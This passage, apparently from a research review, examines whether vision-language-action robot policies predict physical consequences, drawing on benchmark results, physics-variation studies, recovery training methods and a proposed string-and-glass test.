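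The low shares for the VLAs are some evidence against a rich forward model, but the labels are imprecise. One criterion is whether a feature resembles the network's later activations, and a feature for a bowl that stays in view could meet it without forecasting anything. The method also examines features one at a time, whereas a probe can combine many. The "memorized" label doesn't identify lookup tables either, since 83.7% of Cosmos Policy's current-image features had it, compared with 64.1% for π0.5. All the measurements come from the policy's usual behavior, so they could detect only closed-loop predictions. According to a survey described in The Decoder's *World action models give robots the ability to simulate consequences*, even for policies that explicitly predict a future, no metric exists for whether that future is causally consistent with the robot's movement.

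On RoboTwin, LingBot-VA succeeded in 81.6% of trials, Fast-WAM in 67.3% and π0.5 in 44.3%. In nearly all of π0.5's failures, the robot hardly moved, which doesn't look like the result of a bad forecast. Yuan and colleagues report much higher scores for Fast-WAM and π0.5 on the same benchmark (91.8% and 79.8%), so differences in the test setup may explain part of the gap.

### What a success rate leaves open

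Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, argue that success rates cannot show whether VLAs reason about physics at all. They divide a policy's work into *semantic mapping*, which identifies the objects and the goal, and *physical action decision*, which chooses actions to suit mass, friction and other physical conditions. In their view, research on VLAs tacitly assumes that

π(a | z_sem, z_phys) ≈ π(a | z_sem)

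where z_sem is what the vision-language model extracts from the image and instruction, and z_phys is the physical context. If every block in a benchmark weighs the same, a policy can recognize the block, apply the usual push and get full marks without taking weight into account.

A success may therefore reflect correct recognition, physical competence or a test that resembles the training data. Chen and colleagues add that it is unclear where any real competence comes from, because objects new to the robot data may be familiar from pretraining. Benchmarks also contain only feasible instructions, so they can't show whether robot training has destroyed a pretrained model's ability to recognize that something won't work. A high success rate doesn't even show that a policy uses its instructions. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy that received no instructions still scored between 86.0% and 99.6%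 on three of the four LIBERO suites.

Chen and colleagues go too far when they claim that representations learned from static images and text cannot, in principle, encode physical properties. Appearance and descriptions give clues to weight, as Xu's probes showed, and VLAs also learn from recordings of objects responding to a robot. Their point about benchmarks doesn't depend on this claim. An earlier study, *From Intention to Execution* (2025), partly makes the separation they want by scoring a robot's apparent intention apart from its success. Most VLAs had the right intention in 80–100% of cases but completed far fewer tasks. This places the problem in execution but doesn't show that ignorance of physics caused it, since a robot can also fail through imprecise control.

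Chen and colleagues propose keeping the instruction and the type of object fixed while varying physical conditions, so that success requires a different action. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *RoboTwin-Phys*. They varied 13 attributes, including mass (from an eighth to four times the normal value) and friction, and kept only cases that an expert planner could solve. The success rates of three world-action models fell from 87–92% to 39–44%, a loss of about 47 points each. Among the VLAs, π0.5 lost 45 points and Galaxea-VLA lost 55. Learning to predict what normally follows in demonstrations apparently gave little protection when the physics changed. However, the attributes also included camera position, table height and object size, and the overall scores don't separate their effects from those of mass and friction.

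Hidden properties are another problem, because even a perfect forward model would mispredict a throw if given the wrong mass. In *PhyDEX*, Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2026) tested three VLAs on throwing objects whose mass, balance and friction varied independently of their appearance. Overall success was below 3% for all three, but about 89% of failures occurred before the throw, mostly because the robot never got a proper grip. In an easier version of the task, supplying the true properties raised success by 12.5 percentage points for GR00T N1.7 and 24 for ForceVLA. On a real robot with three identical-looking cubes, GR00T N1.7 averaged 10.7% success, while ForceVLA, which senses forces at the wrist, averaged 51.3%.

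Some of these failures therefore happened because the policy lacked information. The improvements don't show that it has a forward model either. A policy can learn from demonstrations to throw heavier objects harder, which is a mapping from mass to command, without predicting where they will land.

### Recovery as evidence of foresight

Demonstrations can teach a robot to go back and pick up a cup it has dropped, so this behavior alone doesn't show that the robot knows what it was trying to achieve. Ordinary recordings contain few mistakes, so a policy that drifts away from them has little to copy. *EgoRecovery* (2026) describes two established remedies. In DAgger, the policy acts and an expert supplies the right actions for the states it reaches, while DART trains the policy to handle disturbed states close to the demonstrations. In *RaC* (2025), people took control from the policy, returned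 the robot to a workable state and continued the step. Policies trained on these recordings learned to back off and try again.

Suppose a block turns sideways as the robot pushes it. If operators record twenty demonstrations of withdrawing the finger, moving it to a corner and pushing the block straight, the training loss will favor withdrawing whenever the image shows a turned block. The policy can learn this without predicting that the block would stay straight or that withdrawing will help.

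Such data can have a considerable effect. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a robotics competition entry trained on demonstrations that contained almost no recoveries, so one failed grasp often ended an episode. The developers generated scripted recoveries, and success at turning on a radio rose from about 50% to 60–75%. With longer training, the main policy closed most of the gap without this data. It may have learned to recover, or it may equally have made fewer mistakes to recover from.

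*FAR* (2026) reports that cloned policies tend to repeat the same mistake after a failure. This is consistent with a reactive policy, but it doesn't rule out a forward model. If the gripper misses and leaves everything in place, a policy without memory receives the same image as before. Even if it predicts the outcome of its action, it will make the same wrong prediction and repeat the attempt.

Disturbances that never occurred in training are more informative. *DynamicVLA* (2026) tests pushes and collisions that are absent from the training data, and objects that move at up to 1 meter per second, above the training limit of 0.75. Still, a rule that keeps steering the gripper towards the object would handle many of these. A better test would use a disturbance that gives the familiar response a new and visible consequence.

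For example, suppose the operator in every recorded recovery frees a jammed block by pulling it towards the robot. In the test, a string ties the block to a glass at the table's edge, so the usual pull would drag the glass off. In a control scene, the string lies in the same place but is cut. The researcher scores only the robot's first movement, before new images can correct it. A policy that foresees the fall should avoid the usual pull when the string is intact and use it when the string is cut. A policy that replays the nearest recovery would pull in both scenes, and one that avoids touching anything near a string would pull in neither. Passing many variations of this test would be good evidence that the policy uses a forward model, if neither its pretraining data nor its demonstrations included these arrangements. Failing would be less informative, because the policy might not have noticed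 the cut.
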